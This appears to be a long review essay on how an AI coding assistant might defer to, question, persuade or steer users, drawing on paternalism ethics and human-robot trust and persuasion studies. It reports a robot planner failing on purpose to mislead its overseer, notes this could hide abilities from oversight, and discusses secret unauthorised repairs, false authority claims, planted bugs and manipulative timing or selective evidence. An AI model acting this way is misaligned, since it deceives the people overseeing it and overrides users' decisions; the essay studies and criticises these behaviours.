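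The assistant's own fallibility can be reason enough to defer when neither it nor the user knows better. If neither knows how a change will affect a live database, the assistant has good reason not to press for it. A tested backup would largely remove that reason, but the assistant would still need the user's permission to make the change. An unauthorised repair takes the decision away from the user even if they never notice it and their trust in the assistant is unaffected.

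### Paternalism and the right to decide

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because the person interfering believes it will benefit them. Secretly repairing the program for the user's sake meets all three conditions. Arguing honestly for the repair isn't paternalistic, because it doesn't interfere with the user's choice. Refusing to remove the pump's dose check isn't paternalistic either, because the assistant refuses for the patients' sake.

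In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) describes the argument for paternalism, which is that if we can prevent people from harming themselves, there is no reason not to. He gives two liberal replies. One is that allowing paternalism does more harm than good in the long run, or less good than banning it strictly. The other is that people have a right of autonomy, which paternalism violates even when the results are good.

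The argument from harm would get weaker as assistants got better at ranking plans. Dworkin makes the related point in *Paternalism* that John Stuart Mill's utilitarian argument for individual liberty can support a presumption against interference but not an absolute ban. A possible answer is that good interventions are hard to tell from bad ones in advance. If assistants can't do so reliably, a rule against all interventions may work better than case-by-case judgement.

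Mill also thought that living in one's own way is part of what makes a life good. On that view, a repair worth 11 when the user chooses it is worth less when the assistant imposes it, and if the difference is more than 1, the imposed repair is worse than the rewrite. A large enough benefit could still outweigh autonomy, though. Kantians deny this. They hold that overruling a competent adult treats the person as a mere means to their own good, and in any case they forbid lying and force, the usual tools of paternalism.

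An absolute ban on interfering with people's choices is hard to defend when they don't know what they are choosing. In Mill's example, a man who can't understand a warning is about to cross a damaged bridge. *Soft* paternalists would stop him long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger, then let him cross if he does. *Hard* paternalists think it is sometimes right to stop him even if he knows. If a rewrite would permanently delete customer records, a soft paternalist would let the assistant pause until the user confirmed they understood this. After that, the decision would be the user's, provided that only their own interests were at stake.

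Paternalists also differ on which mistakes justify interference. *Weak* paternalists would interfere only with means that are likely to defeat the person's own ends, while *strong* paternalists would also interfere with the ends. Ben, who thinks he can rewrite a large program in a day, may be wrong about the means. Carla wants to be rid of the old code for its own sake, so only a strong paternalist could object. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes judgements that are mistaken by the person's own standards, including those of their "true" or "ideal" self, from judgements that are mistaken only by an outside standard. An assistant could abuse this distinction by attributing its own preference for repairs to the user's ideal self and then claiming to serve that self.

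Some philosophers would allow any interference that everyone would agree to if they were suitably informed and motivated. Actual consent is easier to establish than this hypothetical kind. Developers who instruct their coding agents to challenge poor requests have agreed to let the agents argue with them, but not to let the agents make repairs secretly.

### Asking before arguing

A question can resolve much of the assistant's doubt while leaving the decision with the user. Suppose that *q* is 0.8, and that asking "Is there anything that rules out a repair?" reduces the payoff by 0.05 and reliably reveals which plan is better. If the repair is better, the assistant argues for it and gains 0.18 on average. If not, it helps with the rewrite. The expected gain from asking first is therefore 0.8 × 0.18 − 0.05 = 0.094, compared with −0.02 for arguing immediately and 0 for helping with the rewrite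 without comment.

REVOIR applies this reasoning by treating a conversation as an assistance game. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues based its question-answering test on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 questions with more than one possible meaning. REVOIR tracked up to five candidate meanings and compared up to five clarifying questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, two methods that asked questions only to reduce uncertainty gave answers of nearly the same quality as REVOIR's when the first answer was final, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Much of the information they gathered evidently made little difference to the answer.

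In the household-planning test, REVOIR satisfied about half of the users' preferences even without examples from other users. An assistant that always asked did about as well but asked eleven times as many questions. Human annotators agreed with the study's simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. REVOIR looks only one step ahead, so it will undervalue a question whose main use is to make a later question possible.

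### Asking the user or checking the facts

If the repair depends on a fact such as whether a library loses support next month, the assistant can look it up instead of asking the user. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) examined 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated retail and airline customers. Of the classified cases, 89.1% concerned facts about the world, such as a booking or a company rule, and 10.9% concerned what the user wanted. The proportion is probably different for a decision about a rewrite, which depends more on the user's preferences and plans.

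Their system, PROUR, decides where to look by imagining several versions of the user's goal and predicting the agent's next action under each. Let *H* be entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier, let *p<sub>k</sub>* be the predicted distribution of actions under goal *k*, and let *p̄* be the average of these distributions over *K* goals. Then

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)}_{\text{disagreement between goals}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)}_{\text{doubt within each goal}}.$$

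Suppose again that "rewrite" could mean either a new program or tidier code. If the first meaning clearly calls for a rewrite and the second for a repair, all the uncertainty comes from disagreement between goals, and the assistant should ask the user. If the assistant is unsure whether to repair or rewrite under both meanings because it doesn't know about the library, knowing the user's goal wouldn't settle the choice, and it should check the library. PROUR asks when the disagreement between goals exceeds 0.25, checks when the remaining uncertainty exceeds 0.20, and otherwise acts. It considers the user's goal first because the goal may determine which facts matter.

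Li and colleagues compared PROUR with versions that could only ask or only check, using the small model Qwen3-8B as the agent:

| | Retail tasks completed | Airline tasks completed | Average | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 16.8% | 18.0% | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| Asking only | 24.3% | 26.0% | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| Checking only | 15.7% | 30.0% | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| PROUR | 27.0% | 29.3% | 28.2% | 21.3 |

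PROUR beat asking alone by only about three of the 115 retail tasks and fewer than two of the 50 airline tasks. Its advantage over the agent alone was much larger, and also appeared with a stronger agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose average rose from 37.1% to 48.2%. Success fell slightly when the budget exceeded 16 uncertainty assessments per task, which the researchers attribute to a build-up of redundant or barely relevant information.

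PROUR, like REVOIR, aims only to meet the user's goal, but an assistant that doubts the user's plan could use the same methods before it objects. By checking the library first, it might find that the user was right. If it found that the user was wrong, it would have evidence to show them.

Some uncertainties can't be resolved with the information available. For example, a rewrite makes sense only if someone will need the program in two years, and the assistant may not be able to learn that from the user or the files. It can give its estimate and explain what the estimate depends on, but asking more questions won't improve it. If the money and the program belong to the user, the decision to take the risk does too.

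## Ways of steering and their limits

An assistant that leaves the decision to the user can still try to influence it. In the program example, it could start repairing one module, ask the user to accept a repair, or explain why a repair would work better. It could also let the user try both plans and compare them, or ask what they need from the program and let them work out which plan fits. The adaptability model covers only the first method, starting a repair, where the user sees the assistant following another plan.

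### Acting and asking

*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* adds speech to the table-carrying task. The robot can push the table its own way or say "Let's rotate the table clockwise". After a spoken request, the person switches with probability *c*, their *compliance*, instead of α. The robot keeps a belief about both numbers, and with five possible values for each, that belief covers 25 combinations.

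Estimating α and *c* separately gives the robot a reason to ask when pushing has failed. Suppose it starts with all 25 combinations equally likely. After the user refuses two pushes, its mean estimate of α has fallen from 0.5 to 0.17, but its mean estimate of *c* is still 0.5, so it expects a request to be three times as likely to work as another push. But someone who has refused twice is probably also less likely to agree to a request, and a robot that ignores this will overestimate the chance that asking works.

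The researchers first measured how people respond to each approach. They estimated adaptability by dividing the number of times a person switched by the number of disagreements, and compliance by dividing it by the number of requests. Most people followed the first request, and the robot's starting belief reflected this.

In the main experiment, 151 people recruited online worked with one of three robots. All three could push the table. One could also request a specific move, and another could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task".

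| What the robot could do | People who switched | Trust, compared with pushing only |
|---|---|---|
| Push only | 60% | – |
| Push, and say it thought it knew best | 79% | Not shown to be equivalent |
| Push, and request a specific move | 100% | Equivalent, to within half a point out of five |

The requesting robot did significantly better than both others. The difference between 79% and 60% was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that claiming to know best helped.

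The researchers conclude that this claim failed to retain people's trust, but the test doesn't establish that, because a test can also fail to show that two ratings are equivalent when the sample is small. The comments do suggest some irritation. One participant wrote, "he thinks that he knows better than me".

In a follow-up, 52 people worked with a robot that dropped the "I think" and said "I know the best way of doing the task". 90% switched, but the difference from the earlier 79% was again not significant, and trust was similar. The researchers reused the earlier group for comparison, so people were not randomly assigned to the two wordings. Several people still didn't believe the robot.

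The 100% figure probably reflects clarity as much as persuasion. When two people push a table in opposite directions, neither can be sure what the other wants, and a request removes that doubt. Participants also came up with reasons for the robot's preference, such as "it wanted to see the doorway", and had nothing to lose by agreeing. A user who has asked for a rewrite already knows what a repair is and may have a lot to lose by accepting one, so a polite request is unlikely to persuade every such user.

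### Claiming to know best

In the model, a request doesn't change the person's compliance, but the claim to know best can change their adaptability, α. The planner uses a table of probabilities that the claim will move α from each value to every other value. If the robot estimates that someone's adaptability is low, it can make the claim to try to raise it.

To fill in this table, the researchers had people do one round with a silent robot. In the second round, the robot said that it thought it knew the best way, then pushed for the opposite of the plan the person had ended up with. People whose α was at least 0.5 in the first round became very adaptable in the second, while some of the least adaptable didn't change. The researchers don't describe a comparison group that did a second round without hearing the claim, so practice may explain part of the change. If someone had finished the first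 round with the better plan, the robot claimed to know best while pushing for the worse one.

The same step would give a coding assistant a bad incentive. After one refusal, its mean estimate of α is 0.25, which is too low to justify another argument. Suppose that saying "I've fixed thousands of programs like this" would raise α to 0.5. Arguing would then gain 0.18, so the planner would choose to say the sentence first, whether or not it was true, unless saying it carried a penalty greater than that.

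The change also extends beyond the repair, because in this model a user with a higher α is more likely to follow whatever the assistant does next, including its mistakes. Evidence about the code would help the user judge the repair, but the claim only makes them more likely to go along with the assistant. The planner treats the user's mind as another part of the situation to adjust, like the angle of the table.

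### Giving reasons

"I know the best way" barely gives a reason, and participants couldn't check it. The researchers suggest that the robot could have explained that its forward camera couldn't see the door, but they didn't test this. They contrast their result with a driving study in which drivers performed better when given messages such as "There is an obstacle ahead," which a driver can check by looking.

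There is much more evidence about reasons in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or a language model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told which they were talking to. The models had instructions to persuade by providing information.

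The models moved people further than every group of human persuaders did. Their advantage was 8.2 points over ordinary online workers, 5.6 over the winners of a persuasion tournament, 5.9 over professional canvassers and 4.6 over elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24–34% for the human groups.

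The debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the model would have written at any point in their old conversations, but a gap of 4.1 points remained. It disappeared only when the researchers made the models write messages of human length at human speed. These limits also cut checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

Across the 13 groups and conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people moved, and the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75%. These are correlations between averages, so they can't show that adding a claim persuades a particular listener. People were also very bad at noticing errors. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relationship (r = 0.05) with whether they thought their partner had made things up.

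Giving reasons may not always be a respectful way to steer. A coding assistant could make 37 claims in favour of a repair, more than the user has time to check. If the user then agreed, the number of claims might have persuaded them more than the content. Two claims, each with a failing test attached, would probably persuade fewer people, but those people would have a better basis for agreeing.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A user persuaded to repair a program may have to maintain it for years after the persuasion has faded.

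In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, a model raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. So the model's advantage extends to action, at least when the action costs under a pound. The persuaders in all four experiments were strangers to the people they addressed, and none was advising on a plan the listener had made.

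### Letting people discover the payoffs

A user might learn more from trying a plan than from hearing about it. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) replaces the person who copies the robot with one who learns what each combination of actions is worth. This person always chooses the best response to the robot's action, but starts with wrong beliefs about the payoffs.

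In their example, a person and a robot arm clear a table together. The person puts two cups in a bin, and the robot can pick up two bottles. The robot may knock the bin off the table as it reaches for a bottle, and it can't lift the farther one while it is full of water. The person knows neither fact. The payoff is the number of objects that end up in bins:

| Robot's action | Person clears the cups | Also moves the bin | Also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
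|---|---|---|---|
| Stays idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Takes the nearest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Tries to take both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At first the person just clears the cups. After each round, they have a 90% chance of learning the payoffs in the row the robot has chosen, and no chance of learning the others. If the robot tries for both bottles in all three rounds, it fails in the first and then expects 3.6 in the second and 3.96 in the third, for a total of 7.56. Always taking the nearest bottle averages 6.78, and staying idle gives 6. With only two rounds, staying idle would be best, because the second round would not make up for the failure in the first.

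The researchers tested this with 60 people. Their comparison robot assumed that people who learned anything learned the whole table, so it took the nearest bottle first, which seemed to teach them with less loss of reward, and tried for both afterwards. But people learned nothing about the water when the bin was dropped, and in one version six out of ten left the bottle full in the second round. The robot that expected people to learn only what they had seen earned 42% more when it had to infer what they had learned, and 52% more when the experimenters asked them and told the robot.

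Nikolaidis and colleagues also prove that when the robot can tell what the person has learned, it should teach early. Once the person has learned a row, the robot should keep to the best row they know. If teaching them a better one were worthwhile later, it would have been worth more earlier, when more rounds remained.

The experiment didn't include a robot that said "I can't lift that bottle when it's full", though saying so might have saved a round. Demonstrations are more useful when a statement would be hard to believe. For a sceptical user, the assistant could repair one module in a separate copy, rewrite it in another, and let the user run their own tests on both. The user would learn about that module, but perhaps little about the rest.

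Letting the rewrite go wrong would teach the user something too, but they would lose working time without having agreed to the lesson.

### Drawing out the user's own reasons

Motivational interviewing, the counselling style that PUMA imitates, begins with the client's concerns. An assistant working this way might ask Dmitri, who requested a rewrite without much thought, what he wants to be able to do with the program next month. If he says he needs one new feature by Friday, it can ask how each plan would affect that. He may then argue for a repair himself.

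The best evidence for motivational interviewing comes from health care. According to *Training medical students in motivational interviewing using a blended learning approach*, counsellors first used it to treat addiction, and a Cochrane review found that it significantly reduced drinking and did at least as well as the other treatments reviewed.

It is less clear when motivational interviewing works. Frost, Campbell and colleagues (2018) reviewed the existing reviews in *Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing on adult behaviour change*, partly because nobody had established who benefits most. Some trials also can't isolate the effect of the interviewing. In *Effectiveness of behavioural interventions with motivational interviewing on physical activity outcomes*, Zhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared programmes that included it with alternatives that didn't, so other parts of the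 programmes could account for a difference.

Asking and listening had no visible advantage in the policy conversations. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. But the persuaders chose their own approach. They also had about 15 minutes to move a stranger to a fixed position, whereas a counsellor usually works with someone who already has mixed feelings about their own behaviour.

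An assistant can also steer unfairly through the questions it asks. If Dmitri mentions two reasons for a rewrite and one for a repair, and the assistant asks only about the reason for the repair, he will leave with a one-sided argument that feels like his own.

### Resistance to pressure

People sometimes resist a plan because someone is pushing it. In 1966, Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel a threat to their freedom to choose are motivated to restore it, and he called this motivation *psychological reactance*. A user who only slightly prefers a rewrite may insist on one after reading "You need to repair this".

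The adaptability model leaves this out by keeping α fixed. If α instead started at 0.5 and halved with each argument, the second attempt would have a 25% chance of success. That is below the 32% threshold, so the assistant should stop after one refusal. Under reactance, a failed argument both reveals something about the user and makes the next argument less likely to work.

In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) build reactance into simulated people, citing research on health messages. Directive language and repetition make the simulated people more resistant, and a persuader who uses the same strategy more than twice without progress can never succeed with it again. The researchers chose that limit. Their simulation can show how a persuader copes with reactance, but it isn't evidence of how strongly real people feel it.

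People may feel pushed and comply anyway. In the table experiment, one participant said of the robot that made requests that "he wanted to be in control", yet everyone who worked with that robot switched. With more at stake, the same feeling might have led some to refuse. An assistant can reduce the pressure by saying "I'd repair it, but I'll write the new version if you prefer", as long as the offer is sincere.

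### Matching the approach to the person

If people resist for different reasons, a persuader could try to match its approach to the reason. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *DiPS*, study an operator who has to persuade residents to leave before a wildfire reaches them. They treat the resident's beliefs, emotions and sense of danger as hidden, as in a POMDP. Their system learns from past dialogues which of several operator styles tends to succeed after a given kind of reply, without calculating a probability for each possible state. At each turn it picks a style, and a language model writes the message. The only reward in training is a 1 if the resident agrees to leave.

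| | First simulation | People playing residents | Revised simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiPS | 63% | 79% | 92% |
| Language model with no past dialogues | 81% | 74% | 88% |
| Language model drawing on all past dialogues | 78% | 68% | 78% |

DiPS did worst in the first simulation and best with human role-players, though its lead there was small. The percentages are averages over nine characters. In total, DiPS persuaded people in 44 of 54 conversations, compared with 42 for the model with no past dialogues. After seeing these results, Zhang and colleagues gave the simulated residents more realistic obstacles and gave DiPS more detail about residents' concerns, so the 92% reflects both changes. In the revised simulation, a style meant for a different kind of resident succeeded only 51% of the time, which was much worse than not adapting.

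For four characters that also appeared in an earlier study, human operators succeeded in 89% of conversations and the language models in 72%. One of the largest gaps was for Ross, a driver stranded on the road with elderly passengers. Human operators persuaded him 93% of the time and the models 50%. The models often wrote plausible messages without committing to anything concrete, such as sending a vehicle.

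Ross needed transport, not more openness to leaving. An assistant that interprets such a refusal as low openness will either argue more or give up, and both are mistakes. Likewise, a user might refuse a repair because nobody on the team has time to test it. Offering to write the tests would then help more than arguing.

### Training on changes in belief

DiPS learns only from whether the resident finally agrees. Liu and colleagues also reward their persuader for progress during the conversation. After each reply, they put three yes-or-no questions to the simulated person in a separate copy of the dialogue. The questions are whether the persuader understands the person's worries, whether it is persuasive, and whether the person now feels more open to the proposal. Subtracting the probability of "no" from that of "yes" and averaging over the questions gives a belief score, *B*. The reward for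 turn *t* is

$$r_t = \frac{B_t - B_{t-1}}{2}.$$

The persuader also receives 3 points if the person accepts, 1 if they accept subject to a check, −1 if they reach no decision and −3 if they refuse. Another model's rating of the persuader's strategy adjusts this score.

Liu and colleagues trained a small model this way and tested it on 120 new scenarios in areas such as health care and personal finance. It won full acceptance in 52.5% of them, compared with 35.8% for the same model trained without the belief reward and 19.2% for the model trained on the belief reward alone. Conversations with the belief-only model often ended in conditional acceptance, since its training did little to reward pressing for a decision.

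Neither reward depends on whether accepting is good for the person. Liu and colleagues point out that the method could include a question about felt pressure and penalise the persuader for causing it, but they didn't include such a question. The robot that claimed to know best raised openness as a step towards a better way of moving a table, whereas here an increase in openness earns a reward directly.

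The trained persuader asked questions in about 80% of its opening messages, then moved on to detailed plans and requests for commitment. This could look like a counsellor's patience, but training had kept the questions because they led to acceptance. A user therefore can't infer from an assistant's attentive manner that it is considering their interests.

In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026) penalise a fundraising program when someone agrees to donate and then changes their mind. In their simulations, the penalty reduced reversals and slightly increased donations. Such a penalty could discourage a persuader from extracting agreement that people don't mean, but it could also favour commitments that people find awkward to withdraw.

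### What makes influence manipulative

*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) begins by describing manipulation as getting people to do something they weren't initially inclined to do. An honest argument for a repair does this too, so a definition needs something more. *Manipulation and Influence* considers three candidates: that manipulation bypasses or subverts reason, that it is a form of pressure, and that it is trickery. On the trickery account, manipulators try to get someone to believe, want or feel something that, by the manipulators' own standards, that person shouldn't. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this account the most influential but argues that it fails.

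Suppose the assistant tells the user about three similar programs where a repair worked and leaves out two where it failed. This *selective evidence* is trickery if the assistant knows that the failures matter, because it wants the user to be more confident than the evidence warrants. The tactic involves no pressure, and it doesn't obviously bypass the user's reason, since it depends on the user drawing a sensible conclusion from the examples. A defender of the first account would have to say that giving someone a biased sample subverts their reasoning.

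*Repetition* fits the pressure account best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists nagging among the tactics that people could reasonably call manipulative. An assistant that makes the same point five times may be hoping the user will get tired of refusing. Repeating the point gives the user no new reason, so it also sidesteps their judgement about the code. But it needn't trick them, as they may know exactly why they gave in. Repeating a warning because the user has misread it is different.

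A *loaded default* might be a dialogue box with "Repair (recommended)" already selected and the option to rewrite two menus away. If the assistant expects users to click without thinking, it is relying on something other than their reason. The default is also trickery if users will take "recommended" to mean that most developers choose a repair when the assistant knows they don't. It puts only slight pressure on users, though the pressure grows with each extra menu between them and the rewrite. A default that is easy to change, with the reason stated beside it, seems unobjectionable on all three accounts.

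The hardest case for the trickery account is *choosing a moment when the user is tired*. The assistant waits until one in the morning, when the user has been working for ten hours, and then makes an accurate and balanced case for a repair, without adding pressure. This is clearly manipulative on the first account, because the assistant picked the time when the user was least able to think. A defender of the trickery account could reply that the assistant wants the user to give too much weight to their wish to go to bed.

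Each account has other problems. Shouting "Stop!" at someone about to delete a live database bypasses deliberation but isn't manipulative. Truthfully telling a user that the deadline is tomorrow puts pressure on them, but withholding it would be worse. The trickery account depends on what the manipulator believes, so it is hard to apply to a persuader trained to get its suggestions accepted. Such a persuader might learn to leave out inconvenient facts because omitting them works, even if no one intended to mislead.

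Although philosophers disagree, a coding assistant can treat a move as suspect if it is objectionable under any of their accounts. It can also ask whether the move would still work if the user knew why the assistant chose it. Presenting evidence selectively would usually fail that test. Nagging might pass, because it can work even when the user knows the reason for it, so the assistant also has to keep it easy for the user to refuse.

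### Timing an argument by openness

One objection is that estimating a user's openness to decide when to argue is itself manipulative. The estimate is about how easily the user can be swayed, not whether the plan is good. Users may not know that the assistant is making this estimate, and they might object if they did. Someone who watched a friend for signs of weakening before raising a subject would seem calculating, even if everything they then said was true.

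This objection has some force because the model doesn't distinguish between reasons for being open to changing course. Suppose a user would accept a repair with probability 0.25 in the morning, when they would examine it carefully, and 0.5 at 1 a.m., when they just want to finish. Arguing in the morning loses 0.07 on average and arguing at night gains 0.18, so a planner with these estimates would wait until the user was exhausted.

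The opposite answer is that paying attention to someone's readiness is ordinary consideration. A good doctor doesn't explain the options for surgery while the patient is panicking, and a colleague waits for a pause before questioning a design. An assistant that ignored openness would interrupt people at bad moments and, unable to judge when to stop, keep arguing with those who had made up their minds.

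The second answer is more convincing about the estimate, but the first is more convincing about what a planner may do with it. Waiting is fair if the user will be better able to judge the argument later, but not if they will only be less able to resist it. Since α rises in both cases, the assistant needs other information to tell them apart, such as how long the user has been working or whether they are still reading its replies before answering.

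The assistant can also let the user choose when to hear a concern by asking, "I have a concern about the rewrite. Do you want to hear it now or tomorrow?" If the user still agrees to a repair at one in the morning, the assistant can make the changes in a separate copy and check with them again before replacing the original.

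## How trust affects the choice

*Trust* is a hidden quantity that rises and falls with the assistant's performance, whereas α in the adaptability model is fixed. An assistant that takes trust into account has to consider how each action will affect the user's willingness to rely on it later. It therefore has a reason to prove itself before asking for much, but it can also have a reason to mislead the user.

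### Clearing a table

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a POMDP of this kind, which they call the trust-POMDP. A person and a robot arm clear three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or takes over. The team scores as follows:

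| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the person thinks the robot will succeed with probability *p*, letting it take the glass is worth 3*p* − 9(1 − *p*) on average. This is positive only if *p* is above 0.75. For the can, the threshold is about 0.67. The person loses nothing if the robot fails with a bottle, so they should let it try however little they trust it.

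The model represents trust as a number θ from 1 to 7. After each event *e*, such as the robot moving a bottle or the person taking over the glass, trust changes according to

$$\theta_{t+1} = m_e\,\theta_t + n_e + \text{noise}.$$

The person's trust determines *p* for each object, and the probability that they let the robot continue is

$$P(\text{let it continue}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}, \qquad v = p\,r_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,r_{\text{failure}}.$$

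People in this model therefore follow the thresholds only roughly. Someone who thinks the robot has a 60% chance of succeeding with the glass lets it continue 14% of the time, and someone who thinks it has a 90% chance lets it continue 86% of the time. Oddly, a person who is certain that the robot will succeed still intervenes for 27% of bottles but only 5% of glasses, because a bottle is worth less.

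Chen and colleagues estimated the unknown numbers from 222 people recruited online. Each person watched a video of the robot reaching for an object, chose whether to take over, saw the result, and answered four questions about their trust. The robot always succeeded in one round of data collection and often failed in the other. Success raised trust and failure lowered it, with a larger drop when trust had been high. When people took over, their trust stayed about the same or fell slightly. Distrust can persist because someone who always takes over never finds out whether the robot would have succeeded.

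The evidence that trust improves predictions of who takes over is weaker. A model that included trust fitted people's choices slightly better than one without it (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4), but it had at least three more adjustable parameters, which alone would improve the fit somewhat.

### Why the robot starts with the bottles

Suppose a person thinks the robot has a 60% chance of moving the glass safely, and watching it move three bottles raises this to 80%. In fact, the robot never fails. If it reaches for the glass first, the person lets it continue 14% of the time, so the attempt is worth 0.43 on average. If it moves the bottles first, the person lets it continue 65% of the time, and the attempt is worth 1.94. The robot has to move the bottles anyway, so it loses almost nothing by moving them first.

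Chen and colleagues compared this planner with one that ignored trust and went for the most valuable objects first. The robot always succeeded in both conditions, and it estimated trust from its model without seeing people's ratings. In an online experiment with 201 people, participants took over 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass with the trust-aware planner. In an experiment with a real robot and 20 people, nobody took over for the can, and participants took over 71% less often for the glass. Total rewards were significantly higher in both experiments (*p* = 0.006 and *p* = 0.004).

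Average trust did not differ significantly between the planners. The researchers suggest that early successes affect trust more, so people who let the robot take the glass first gained a lot of trust when it succeeded. The trust-aware robot may have done better mainly because it left the glass until people had seen it succeed with other objects. A robot that always started with the safest object might have done equally well, but the experiments didn't include one.

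A coding assistant could repair a small module before proposing to repair the whole program. This is fair if success with the module is good evidence that the assistant can repair the rest. If the assistant chose the module because it was unusually easy, the user would trust the assistant more than the repair justified.

### Failing on purpose

The planner behaves differently when the robot is unreliable. Chen and colleagues next assumed that the robot would drop the glass 90% of the time, so letting it try was worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8. The planner then had the robot reach for the glass first, because the person trusted the robot least at the start and was most likely to take over then.

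In another version of the task, the robot could also fail deliberately with any object, and the reward for moving a bottle was reduced to 0.3. The best policy began with the can, to find out how much the person trusted the robot. If the person took over, the robot went for the glass next. If the person let it continue, the robot concluded that their trust was too high, so it failed on purpose with the bottles before reaching for the glass, by which time the person was likely to stop it.

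The rewards explain why the robot fails deliberately. Failing with all three bottles gives up at most 0.9 in reward, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that the person lets the robot take the glass by more than 0.9/7.8, or about 12 percentage points. If the bottles were worth 1 each, as in the original task, the drop would have to exceed 38 points.

In 10,000 simulated runs, this policy scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for one designed to maximize trust. The researchers didn't test it on people. Nobody programmed the robot to deceive, but it could fail on purpose, and misleading the person was useful because the robot's reward counted only the objects.

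This matters for alignment because the person is the safeguard against the robot's mistakes and judges the robot by watching what it does. Once the robot fails on purpose to influence that person, they can no longer tell from its record what it can do. The deception here protects the glass, but a robot with a worse objective could use the same method to hide an ability from the people overseeing it.

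### Saying so instead

The robot had unusually few options. It couldn't speak, which is why Chen and colleagues considered deliberate failure. It also had to reach for every object eventually, so it couldn't leave the glass to the person. A robot that could say "I drop glasses nine times out of ten" would do better in the model. If the person believed it, they would almost always take over the glass, and the robot could still move the bottles properly.

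The statement is also more precise than a staged failure. The model has a single level of trust for all objects, so a staged failure with a bottle makes the person doubt the robot with everything. A person who has watched it drop three bottles may be right to take over the glass, but they now wrongly believe that it handles bottles badly. A coding assistant that is good at small repairs and bad at database migrations could plant a bug in a repair to make the user check its migrations. Or it could say that its migrations often fail and suggest trying this one on a copy first.

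An honest statement works only if the assistant knows how reliable it is and the user takes the warning seriously. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tested a version of this approach. Participants answered science questions or, if they were doctors, diagnosed patients. They saw an AI's answer, made a final choice, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

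The researchers then had the AI give reasons that its answer might be wrong when trust was above 8, and reasons in its favour when trust was below 5. In a test with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and 30 people in each group, the reasons came from the model's own attempts at the question:

| | Same advice at every trust level | Reasons adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted at high trust | 56% | 42% |
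| Correct answers rejected at low trust | 65% | 44% |
| Correct final decisions at high or low trust | 58% | 68% |

A forced ten-second pause also helped people whose trust was high. A message saying that the AI was thinking, shown when it was doing no extra reasoning, didn't improve distrustful people's decisions. The honest methods worked better than the staged message, but the study tested only one such trick.

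Still, an assistant that shows its doubts only to trusting users is choosing which evidence each user sees, and a distrustful user gets the argument for the answer without the argument against it. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust. A coding assistant could go further by giving every user both sides, starting with the one that user is likely to neglect.

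The system may also have to ask users how much they trust it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the history of answers and outcomes, and the best correlated at only 0.51 with the ratings people gave. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) explains that trust is an attitude and reliance is a choice, so behaviour can be misleading. A user with a deadline in an hour may accept a repair they don't trust.

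### Users who do the opposite

How the assistant should respond also depends on what users do when they distrust it. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, compared two models of this behavior. In the *disuse* model, a person who doesn't trust the robot ignores its recommendation and decides alone, while in the *reverse-psychology* model, they do the opposite of what it recommends.

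In their simulation, a robot scans a series of 15 sites for threats and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear before entering each one. The person follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust,

$$\text{trust} = \frac{s}{s+f},$$

where *s* represents good experiences with the robot and *f* represents bad ones. Advice that proves right adds 10 to *s*, and advice that proves wrong adds 20 to *f*, since failures usually affect trust more than successes do.

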